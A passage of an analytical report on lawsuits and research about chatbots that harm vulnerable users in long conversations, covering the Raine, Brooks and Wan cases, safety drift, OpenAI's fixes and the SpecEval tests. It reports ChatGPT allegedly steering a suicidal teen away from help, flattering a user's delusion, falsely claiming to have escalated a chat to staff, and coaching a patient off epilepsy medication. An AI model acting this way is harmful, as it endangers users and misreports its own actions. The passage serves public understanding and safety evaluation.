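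OpenAI had good reasons not to copy the limit. A programmer may need a hundred turns to fix a piece of software, and cutting off someone in despair could itself do harm. ChatGPT did suggest breaks during very long sessions, but users could ignore them.

The August statement also described two related failures. The software that blocks dangerous replies had sometimes let them through because it rated them as less severe than they were. ChatGPT might also fail to recognize a delusion as dangerous. If a user who hadn't slept for two nights said he was invincible and could drive around the clock, ChatGPT might explore the idea with curiosity, reinforcing it.

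OpenAI wrote that it had learned "over time" about the weakness in long conversations, but gave no date. The date could matter in court because it bears on whether the company knew of the risk while Adam was using ChatGPT. Microsoft's admission was public more than two years before he died, and it concerned a chatbot that ran on an OpenAI model.

### Adam Raine's conversations

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry and chemistry homework. According to Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* in his parents' lawsuit, he started telling it about his loneliness and anxiety late that autumn. By January, ChatGPT was discussing suicide methods with him. He died on 11 April 2025. Five days earlier, it had allegedly offered to draft a suicide note.

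The most serious allegation of manipulation concerns Adam's message that he wanted someone to find evidence of his plans and stop him. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT urged him to keep the evidence out of sight and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." If the complaint quotes this fairly, ChatGPT discouraged a boy from asking for help and offered itself instead.

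In another exchange, ChatGPT told Adam that his brother had met only the version of him that he let people see, while it had "seen it all" and was "still your friend". The Raines present this as an attempt to separate him from his family. PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny* includes Adam's preceding message, which said that his brother was only "friends with what I show him" and that ChatGPT knew more about him. The reply therefore repeated and strengthened Adam's own idea, which is still harmful but looks more like sycophancy than a plan to isolate him.

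OpenAI's moderation software was scanning the conversations. According to Fortune (2025), Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and the software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. Tech Policy Press reports that 181 of these scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%.

The gap between 213 and 1,275 mentions is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChatGPT writes much longer messages than most users and a reply that recommends a suicide hotline presumably counts as a mention. The flags are stronger evidence. A single message is easy to misjudge, but software could have detected the pattern in hundreds of flags on one account over a few months. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems tracked their son's decline and never stopped it.

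### The dispute over OpenAI's written rules

In their complaint, the Raines also blame two revisions of OpenAI's rules. They allege that ChatGPT refused outright to discuss self-harm when it came out in 2022. On 8 May 2024, OpenAI told it to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation", but also not to encourage or enable self-harm. On 12 February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and asked for "extra care in risky situations" instead. Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold.

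The timing is weak evidence that the February revision caused this, since training can lag behind a new Model Spec. A boy whose depression was getting worse might also have written more messages whatever the rules were. OpenAI said in its August statement that it had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond in supportive language, so the May 2024 text may have described what ChatGPT already did.

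Criticism of the instruction never to quit the conversation is more convincing. The instruction has a humane purpose, because a flat refusal may leave a suicidal person feeling rejected. But it also keeps that person in a long conversation, where OpenAI itself says the safeguards may fail.

The Raines could argue that ChatGPT broke its written rules even if they couldn't prove that the revisions had any effect. Even the February text, as their complaint describes it, required ChatGPT to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm", and the April replies they quote did the opposite. The 24 April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering played no part, since OpenAI released it after Adam's death.

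### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI answered the lawsuit on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death "a tragedy" but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. PolitiFact reported that OpenAI also argued he had broken ChatGPT's terms, which prohibit using it for suicide or self-harm.

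The hundred referrals don't contradict the Raines' account. In August, OpenAI itself gave the example of a model that offers a hotline first and a dangerous answer later, and both sides may be quoting accurately from different parts of the same chat history. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to whether ChatGPT caused his death, but they also made him the kind of user the safeguards were for. OpenAI's argument about its terms of use seems weakest, because it treats a suicidal teenager's messages as misuse even though OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to respond to such messages with support.

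No court appears to have decided between these accounts. On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge combined the lawsuit with eleven others (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move, but the Raines, who had sued months before most of the others, opposed it. The judge paused all twelve cases until a trial judge could take over. That month, OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment and said the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more cases (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026). The families were still fighting OpenAI in San Francisco when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* on 1 December 2026.

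### Allan Brooks and the theory of numbers

One of the other eleven cases involves a delusion. Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old who runs a recruiting business in Ontario, had used ChatGPT for emails and recipes since 2023. In May 2025 he asked it to explain pi. Within weeks, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*, ChatGPT had persuaded him that he had invented a new branch of mathematics, which it named "chronoarithmics", and that his discovery could break the encryption protecting global payments.

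Brooks was skeptical throughout, and asked for a reality check more than 50 times. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, ChatGPT replied, "Not even remotely crazy." It said no when he wondered whether it was stuck in role-play, and cited code they had supposedly tested together. When his brother suspected mania, it said the brother hadn't seen the whole process. The complaint says Brooks spent over 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, neglected his work and meals, and wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police with ChatGPT's help.

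He stopped believing in his discoveries when he asked a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". This wasn't a controlled comparison, because Gemini is a different model. But Gemini also hadn't written hundreds of earlier messages praising the theory, so starting a fresh conversation may have made the difference.

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who had doubted the company's fixes for sycophancy, analyzed part of the transcript. He ran more than 200 ChatGPT messages from one conversation through OpenAI's own software for detecting behavior that may reinforce delusions.

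| Behavior detected | Share of ChatGPT's messages |
|---|---|
| Affirming that the user is unique | 90.9% |
| Unwavering agreement | 85.9% |
| Excessive validation | 83.2% |
| Constant positivity | 81.8% |

These rates come from a single conversation, and rates varied between conversations. They show that flattery was pervasive in this one, but finding out whether it increased as the conversation grew would require comparing early messages with late ones. The results suggest that OpenAI could have detected the pattern, because its own tool found it.

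After Gemini's answer, Brooks confronted ChatGPT. It resisted at first, then admitted that it had reinforced a false narrative and claimed to have sent the conversation to OpenAI's staff for review, which it had no way of doing. The complaint treats the confession as a sign that OpenAI knew what was happening to him. That inference is weak, because a model that agrees with a user who thinks he has made a great discovery may also agree when he says the model has hurt him. A later email from a human support agent is better evidence. The agent wrote that the case "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards".

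Brooks's conversations began after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update, so the restored version of GPT-4o could evidently still flatter someone for weeks.

### Why long conversations go wrong

OpenAI has not explained why safety training degrades, but several causes are plausible, and more than one may affect the same conversation.

**Early instructions become a small part of the text.** The system prompt stays the same length as a conversation grows. If it has 1,000 words and each exchange adds 300, it makes up 77% of the text after one exchange and about 1% after 300 exchanges. Developers train models to give these instructions priority, so the prompt's share of the text doesn't measure its influence, but a long conversation still contains far more other text that can affect the model's replies.

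**The model continues the pattern in the conversation.** By the third week, Brooks's conversation was mostly ChatGPT praising his theory, so the most natural continuation was more praise. Marc Augustin, a German psychiatrist, describes how sycophancy combines with two other behaviors, copying the user's way of speaking and personalizing replies. In Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*, he says the last two make people feel they are talking "not to a system, but to someone".

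Experiments suggest that models also have trouble abandoning an early mistake. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) split the instructions for tasks such as coding and mathematics into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 39% lower than when the models got everything at once. Their best results fell only slightly, but they became much less consistent. The models often guessed at missing information early and then held on to the guess. These short conversations about ordinary tasks can't show what happens to a safety rule after a thousand messages, but they make it easier to see how ChatGPT could have accepted Brooks's theory early on and built on it for weeks.

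A model can also drift out of its role as an assistant. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues had three openly available models play 275 kinds of character and recorded each network's internal activity. The characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the models' usual assistant. In simulated conversations, coding kept the models near that role, while therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI pulled them away from it. The further they moved, the more likely they were to give harmful replies. Keeping the internal activity within its normal range made the models more stable. A long coding session did not cause the same drift, so length alone does not explain it. The risk seems greatest when a conversation is both long and emotional, as Adam's was.

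**Training and tests consist mostly of short exchanges.** A model that learned to recommend a hotline in reply to a single message may not do so after months of intimate conversation. *MindEval* introduced a test that uses simulated therapy sessions because most existing mental-health tests used multiple-choice questions or judged single replies.

**Memory can carry the problem into the next chat.** A new conversation used to start without anything from the old one, and Microsoft relied on this when it limited Bing's sessions. OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory in April 2025, a month before Brooks asked about pi. His lawyers argue that stored details about his interests helped ChatGPT sustain the delusion. Even if memory doesn't increase sycophancy overall, it may carry a mistaken belief forward, so starting a new chat may protect the user less than it seems to.

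Transcripts of real conversations show the result but do not separate its causes. Stanford researchers collected the chat logs of 19 users, with more than 391,000 messages in almost 5,000 conversations, according to Newsbeast's *Η σκοτεινή πλευρά της ΑΙ*. More than 15% of the users' messages showed signs of delusional thinking, and the chatbots agreed with over half of these. In almost 38% of their replies, the chatbots told users that they had special importance or abilities. OpenAI, which had helped fund the study, objected that it covered a small number of cases chosen because they involved reports of harm or delusions, and that the results did not reflect its newer models or typical use. Most of the conversations were indeed with GPT-4o. Both points limit what the figures can show about ordinary users today, but they matter less for understanding how a bad conversation develops, since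 a random sample might contain hardly any bad conversations.

### What a short test can't measure

Even a very reliable model would eventually fail in a long enough conversation. As an invented example, suppose each reply has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, regardless of the others. The chance of at least one dangerous reply in n turns is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The risk is about 1.5% for 15 turns and about 63% for 1,000 turns. On these assumptions, users like Adam would face a high risk even if the model never got worse.

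But drift means that the replies aren't independent, so the failure rate may rise during a conversation. If the rate is 0.1% per reply for the first 15 turns and 1% after that, the chance of at least one dangerous reply in 100 turns is about 58%, compared with about 10% at a constant 0.1%. A test that stops at 15 turns would give the same result in both cases.

Failures may also cluster, because each bad reply becomes part of the text the model continues. In 1,000 conversations of 1,000 turns each, 1,000 dangerous replies would be a rate of 0.1%. If the failures were independent, about 630 conversations would contain at least one, usually just one or two. If drift caused them, two conversations might contain 500 each, which is much closer to what Brooks describes. An average over all replies can therefore hide severe harm to a few users.

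### OpenAI's fixes

OpenAI reported its first result for long conversations two months after the August statement. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations". It had also begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models, and it revised the Model Spec to say that models should pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk and avoid affirming "ungrounded beliefs" that may be related to distress. The guidance on ungrounded beliefs would have applied directly to Brooks.

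In May 2026, OpenAI announced a remedy for risks that build up over several chats. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. If a user talks about suicide on Monday and asks an innocent-looking question in a new chat on Tuesday, ChatGPT can take the first chat into account. OpenAI had said in August 2025 that it was researching this problem, and it followed through about nine months later.

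The latest figures come from Digital Trends, which summarized a Wall Street Journal report of 10 October 2026.

| Date | What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Difficult long conversations | Over 95% reliability |
| May 2026 | Long single conversations about suicide or self-harm | 50% improvement in safe responses |
| May 2026 | Risks spread over several conversations about suicide or self-harm | 39% improvement with GPT-5.5 Instant |
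| October 2026 | Extended simulated conversations about self-harm | About 99% of replies followed safety policies, up from 86% for an earlier model |

OpenAI took all of these measurements itself, and they are hard to compare. It did not explain whether 95% referred to replies or whole conversations. A failure in one conversation in 20 would be a fairly good result on a deliberately difficult test, but if one reply in 20 failed, almost every long conversation would contain a failure. OpenAI also did not publish the starting points for the 50% and 39% improvements, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%.

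The October 2026 figure is clearer because it refers to replies. Failures fell from 14 in 100 to about 1 in 100, a large improvement. But if failures were independent, a 1% rate would give a 63% chance of at least one in 100 replies, so a 99% compliance rate is less reassuring for someone who sends 300 messages a day. This doesn't mean that most long conversations end badly, because not every breach of policy is dangerous and a simulated crisis is harder than ordinary use.

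Whether an answer counts as a failure also depends partly on the grader. OpenAI's clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers about self-harm and suicide from the October 2025 model than from GPT-4o. However, experts agreed only 71–77% of the time across OpenAI's mental-health reviews. OpenAI used language models to grade its standard safety tests. On those tests, the October update raised the score for withholding self-harm instructions from 0.805 to 0.890. The published tests include no separate score for long conversations.

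### What outside tests found

Outside researchers have confirmed the direction of OpenAI's results, but not the exact figures. In the longest test, a team from the City University of New York and King's College London, led by the doctoral researcher Luke Nicholls, invented a user called Lee. Over 116 turns, Lee's curiosity about whether the world is a simulation turned into psychosis. International Business Times UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness' as New AI Safety Tests* reports how five models responded.

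GPT-4o accepted Lee's belief in a "malevolent mirror entity" and suggested contacting a paranormal investigator. GPT-5.2 refused to write a letter explaining the delusion to his family, and proposed one admitting that he was overwhelmed and needed support. Both GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 remained safe as the conversation grew longer. Grok 4.1 Fast praised Lee's "clarity" when he described suicide as transcendence, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro treated the people in his life as threats. Nicholls concluded that the failures come from companies' choices, not from the technology. The contrast between models supports his conclusion, but Lee was only one simulated person, and 116 turns is less than half the number of messages Adam reportedly sent in a day.

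The research group Transluce also found that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs, according to Digital Trends. The company Mpathic tested six models on 300 suicide role-plays designed by 50 clinicians. Models generally did better when the risk was explicit than when it was subtle, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Each role-play lasted 10 to 15 turns, ending at about the point where Microsoft had said Bing's trouble began.

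### Reminders and false alarms

A company can also repeat its instructions during a conversation to keep them close to the latest message. In 2025, Anthropic added reminders to long conversations in which it instructed Claude to avoid flattery and to watch for signs of mania, psychosis or loss of contact with reality. Some users complained that Claude then turned cold in the middle of ordinary work, or treated their enthusiasm for a creative project as a symptom.

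Wrongly flagging users is hard to avoid when the condition is rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, or 700 in a million. Among a million users, a detector that flagged 99% of these people and only 1% of everyone else would flag 693 people correctly and 9,993 wrongly. About 14 users would get an unnecessary intervention for each one who needed it. A reminder based only on the length of the conversation is cruder still, because it reaches everyone who keeps a chat open for a long time, including novelists and programmers at work.

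OpenAI checked whether its safety summaries affected ordinary replies, and users in its internal tests had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and an inaccurate note about a user's suicidal thoughts could make ChatGPT overly cautious in later conversations.

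## Attachment to GPT-4o and its withdrawal

After OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update, GPT-4o remained the default model for most ChatGPT users for another three months. Around the start of August 2025, the company admitted that the model had sometimes fallen short "in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". On 7 August it released GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

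### Removed and restored within a week

OpenAI gave users no notice period before withdrawing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. According to release notes quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025), ChatGPT would open old GPT-4o conversations in GPT-5. Someone returning to a months-long conversation would therefore get replies from a different model.

Some of the reactions resembled those of Replika's users in 2023. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes several that The Verge found on Reddit. One user wrote that it "feels like someone died". Another was scared to talk to GPT-5 "because it feels like cheating". Other users had more practical complaints. One had used GPT-4o for creative ideas and other models for logic and research, and lost this setup overnight.

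Forum posts can't show how many people felt this way, but OpenAI quickly reversed its decision. On 8 August, chief executive Sam Altman announced that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He wrote that OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much people cared about what they liked in GPT-4o (post quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*).

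Altman also wrote that OpenAI had been closely tracking people's attachment to particular models "for the past year or so". That makes the sudden removal harder to excuse, because the company should have expected it to distress users.

Free users did not get GPT-4o back. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* (2025) objected that the $20 monthly fee left many vulnerable people without their companion. The fee was also a poor safety measure, because the people most attached to GPT-4o had the most reason to pay it.

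### What OpenAI knew about dependence

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published two linked studies of dependence in March 2025. The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), analyzed more than 3 million real conversations. The researchers concentrated on people who spoke to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to create stronger attachment than typing. They used language models to search the transcripts for signs such as pet names, affection or requests for support, and no human read the transcripts, to protect users' privacy.

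A small group of people accounted for much of the emotional conversation. Among about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English, most rarely or never showed any given sign of it. In the top tenth of users, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

The researchers also received 4,076 survey responses in November 2024. Only a minority of users considered ChatGPT a friend, but both heavy users and a random comparison group seemed sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality. Heavy users reported slightly more distress from these changes. OpenAI therefore had a warning from its own users nine months before it replaced GPT-4o overnight.

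For the second study, a four-week trial, OpenAI and MIT recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive or unhealthy use.

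Phang and colleagues reported that, after accounting for time spent with the chatbot, people assigned to use it by voice were less lonely and less dependent on it than those assigned to text. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the full trial report, withdraws that conclusion in its revised abstract and reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. It still reports that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had.

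This result doesn't prove that ChatGPT made anyone dependent. Nobody was assigned to use it for longer, so lonely people may have turned to it more, long sessions may have replaced time with friends, or both could be true of the same person. On average, participants ended the month less lonely but less sociable. Because every participant used a chatbot, it is impossible to know whether ChatGPT caused either change.

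By spring 2025, OpenAI had good evidence that dependence was concentrated among a few heavy users. That was reason enough to test new models for dependence, even though no one had yet established the cause.

### More than a million people a week

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many people showed signs of trouble in a given week. It did not say how many users it had, so the table uses two figures from August 2025, Willison's 700 million weekly users and the 800 million cited by Daring Fireball.

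| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | At 700 million users | At 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,050,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,050,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 490,000 | 560,000 |

Some people appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change significantly as its methods improved, and that detecting rare conversations means accepting some false alarms. Its methods could also miss people who are attached, such as someone who asks ChatGPT to make every decision but never expresses affection for it.

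### The October revision of the Model Spec

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on the same day. Under the new guidance, its models should not affirm beliefs that have no basis in reality, and they should support and respect users' relationships with other people.

OpenAI illustrated both ideas with sample replies. When a frightened user says that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, the model acknowledges his fear but tells him that no aircraft can do that. In April, by contrast, ChatGPT had praised a user who reported hearing radio signals through the walls. In the example about reliance, a user prefers talking to AI over talking to people. The model replies, "I'm here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them," and then asks what makes talking to ChatGPT feel easier. The question is sensible, but it also encourages the user to continue the conversation.

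OpenAI said the revision made "some of our longstanding goals more explicit". Some evidence supports this. The April 2025 text already asked the assistant to behave more like a colleague than a close friend, and to encourage distressed users to seek support. OpenAI had also been studying attachment since at least 2024.

The other reading is that OpenAI wrote the rule after the harm. It published the new wording two months after Adam Raine's parents sued, and almost three months after it admitted GPT-4o's weakness. Before October, it had no published rule on what ChatGPT should do when a user withdrew from other people. It had no release test for this either, as OpenAI acknowledged in its addendum to the GPT-5 system card.

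Both readings may be correct, because a company can have a goal for years without making it a rule. But people outside OpenAI could not hold it to a goal it had not written down. OpenAI says it aims to write the Model Spec ahead of its models' behavior, but it released the retrained model on 3 October and published the rule 24 days later.

The revised Model Spec also states that OpenAI will not allow its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. The words "used for" suggest a person misusing the model, so this commitment may not cover a chatbot that manipulates its own user.

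### A release test for emotional reliance

OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. It claimed that the October update had reduced undesired responses by 65–80%, where the 80% was its estimate for emotional reliance in actual use. OpenAI also published two other measurements of the same problem.

| What OpenAI measured | Compared with | Result for emotional reliance |
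|---|---|---|
| Replies in actual use | GPT-5 of 15 August | About 80% fewer undesired replies |
| More than 1,000 difficult test conversations, graded automatically | GPT-5 of 15 August | 97% acceptable, up from about 50% |
| 507 replies to difficult conversations, judged by clinicians | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |

The second row probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so those models were bound to score poorly. Some of the failures may also have been due to chance, since a model can answer the same message well one time and badly another. A new model would then score somewhat better on these cases even if it were no better than the old ones.

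The clinicians found a smaller improvement. That result is imprecise because they agreed with each other 71–77% of the time, and two people answering by coin toss would agree half the time.

Disagreement does not necessarily mean that the true improvement was smaller, because random errors alone can make a large improvement look modest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true rate of undesired replies falls from 50% to 10%, an 80% reduction. If each clinician independently judges 85% of replies correctly, two of them will agree about 75% of the time. They will count 50% of replies as undesired before the update and 22% after it, a 56% reduction.

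Systematic disagreement among experts would be more serious. One psychologist may think it kind to direct a lonely user toward friends, while another may think the user will feel rejected. An automated grader trained to prefer replies that direct the user toward friends could give a model 97%, even if many experts would have wanted a different reply. OpenAI also recruited the clinicians, and its network both wrote ideal answers and rated the models' replies, so the review was not fully independent.

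None of these figures measures dependence itself. OpenAI did not report whether fewer than 0.15% of users showed heightened attachment after the update. The update did not retrain GPT-4o, which paying users could still choose. However, OpenAI had begun redirecting some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

### The final retirement

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered more warmth and more ways to adjust the chatbot's tone, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people used.

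The 0.1% figure was low partly because of OpenAI's own choices. Only paying users could get GPT-4o, and they had to select it from a submenu for each new chat, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI’s Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's reporting. The Journal said 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put the number at about 100,000, based on an estimated 100 million daily users.

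OpenAI's announcement did not mention safety. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had said in internal meetings that they found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer models. The public reasons could still be true, but OpenAI left out the reason users most needed to judge whether to keep relying on the model. In the same post, the company promised to be clear about "what's changing and when", a promise that did not cover its reasons for the changes.

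Altman had promised "plenty" of notice, and users got 15 days. That was enough time to export some work, but very little for someone who had come to treat GPT-4o as their main source of support. Business customers kept the model in Custom GPTs, their own customized versions of ChatGPT, until 3 April. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, outside developers could continue to build on it through OpenAI's programming interface. Some users tried to recreate their companion that way.

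### The death of Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, died on or about 12 February 2026, the day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o. Her parents, Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu, sued OpenAI and Altman on 27 October. They allege that GPT-4o helped her stop taking the medication that controlled her epilepsy.

According to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026), the complaint states that Wan had used ChatGPT since 2023 for things like relationship advice and insurance questions. By 2025 she was allegedly sending it more than 1,500 messages a week and talking less with her parents. After Amazon told her she would lose her job, she worried that the drug was affecting her speech and would hurt her in interviews.

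In January 2026 Wan asked ChatGPT about reducing her dose. The lawsuit alleges that GPT-4o wrote a schedule that took her dose to zero in about 25 days, advised her not to tell her doctors, and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed what she was doing. It allegedly attributed her doctors' advice to "risk aversion". The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT and found that she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. Her neurologist told the newspaper that he would not have considered taking her off the drug.

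If these accounts are accurate, the case combines sycophancy with emotional reliance. GPT-4o supported what Wan already wanted to do, and she had come to consult it so often that she might weigh its reassurance against her doctors' advice. The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. A test found the drug at about one-fifth of the usual minimum therapeutic level, but her parents will still have to prove that ChatGPT's advice caused her death.

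Their lawyers also use the Model Spec against OpenAI. They point out that users cannot override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, while its guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. They argue that OpenAI knew how to write a firm limit and could have written one for prescription advice.

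A ban on all such advice would also rule out answers to the reasonable questions people ask ChatGPT about side effects and missed doses. Moving the rule to a higher level would not have guaranteed that GPT-4o followed it, either. But OpenAI would find it hard to call the danger unforeseeable, because its October 2025 Model Spec lists "providing incorrect medication dosages" as an example of an error a model might make.

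OpenAI called the case "an incredibly heartbreaking situation". It said that Wan had used an older model that is no longer available, that newer models are better at recognizing when someone needs urgent attention, and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. When the case was reported, no court had ruled on the allegations and OpenAI had not yet answered them in court.

The reply about newer models also helps the parents' argument. If OpenAI had kept to its August 2025 decision to withdraw GPT-4o, Wan could not have chosen the model in ChatGPT five months later. Nobody can know whether GPT-5 would have refused to write the schedule, but OpenAI itself says it had safer models by then, and it still offered the older one to paying users.

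### Keeping or removing a model people love

Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, cried when he learned that OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o. He says it talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April, helped him manage chronic pain and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents, according to OODA Loop's *Inside OpenAI’s Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*. Wan's parents, by contrast, allege that GPT-4o weakened their family relationship.

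Clinicians who spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez took the attachment seriously. Stephanie Johnson, a psychologist, said that people who are socially isolated or neurodivergent might benefit from practicing social skills with a friendly chatbot, and that some users would grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend. Users have also become attached to other models. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a funeral that admirers held for Anthropic's retired Claude 3 Sonnet less than two weeks before the backlash.

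The best argument for keeping GPT-4o was that adults may choose their own tools and company, including ones that others find unhealthy. That argument is weaker when the model misleads the user, and it doesn't cover people who never chose the model. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions. She says he used it to write false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026).

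Nobody has published a count of the people GPT-4o helped and the people it harmed. Testimonials and lawsuits can't provide one, since both come from people with unusually strong experiences. OpenAI could have learned more by asking attached users how they were doing before and after each of the two times it removed the model.

OpenAI could also have reduced both kinds of harm in August 2025 by restoring GPT-4o with a fixed end date a few months away. Users would have had time to adjust and would have known how long the model would last. Instead, Altman tied its future to usage, which gave devoted users a reason to keep using it.

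Offering a warmer replacement was also reasonable, since Cheng and colleagues had found that a chatbot can be friendly without endorsing everything a user does. But people who grew attached to the replacement could lose it as well. OpenAI had shaped GPT-5.1 partly around feedback from people who liked GPT-4o, and retired it from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, 26 days after retiring GPT-4o.

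## Tests of whether models follow their written rules

When families sue over GPT-4o, OpenAI replies that its newer models behave better. Screenshots of single replies can't confirm or refute that claim, so researchers have scored chatbots' answers to large sets of test questions or searched real conversations for signs of harm.

### Turning one clause into a score

To measure compliance with a behavior specification, one first splits it into statements that can be checked separately. *SpecEval* automated most of the remaining steps. Its procedure would work roughly like this for OpenAI's rule against sycophancy (the café and the numbers in the last step are invented):

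1. A language model reads the rule and proposes situations that would test it, such as a user sharing work they are proud of.
2. The same model writes a message for each situation. In one, a user has quit her job to open a cat café. She pastes in a budget that leaves out the rent and asks what the chatbot thinks.
3. A judge, also a language model, rates each attempt from 1 to 5, and the test writer uses the ratings to look for better questions. The researchers keep 20 questions per statement, spread evenly across the ratings, and check a small sample of all the questions by hand.
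4. The chatbot answers. Suppose it calls the café an inspiring leap and doesn't mention the rent.
5. The judge reads the rule, some examples of good and bad answers, and the chatbot's answer. It decides whether the answer complies and explains why. This answer should fail, because it praises the plan and leaves out the most important problem.
6. The score is the share of answers that comply. If 14 of the 20 do, the chatbot scores 0.70.

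The researchers choose questions that should produce both good and bad answers, so a chatbot's score depends on how hard the questions are. A score of 0.70 would therefore not mean that the chatbot flatters 30% of its users. The score is more useful for comparing models that answered the same questions.

### What SpecEval found

The study tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba on 118 statements, using 2,360 questions. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published something the researchers considered a behavior specification. For these three, the main test was whether each company's models followed its own rules, according to a judge from the same company.

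| Company | Document | Statements | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Constitution of 2023 | 49 | 0.816 |
| OpenAI | Model Spec of April 2025 | 46 | 0.759 |
| Google | Rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot, from 2022 | 23 | 0.64 |

Google's low score is weak evidence of a broken promise, because the researchers tested Gemini models on rules from a paper about a different chatbot. OpenAI's result is more informative. GPT-4.1 scored below its average on some important statements, including those on political manipulation and regulated advice. Users could not override the rule on political manipulation, but that evidently didn't guarantee that the model would follow it.

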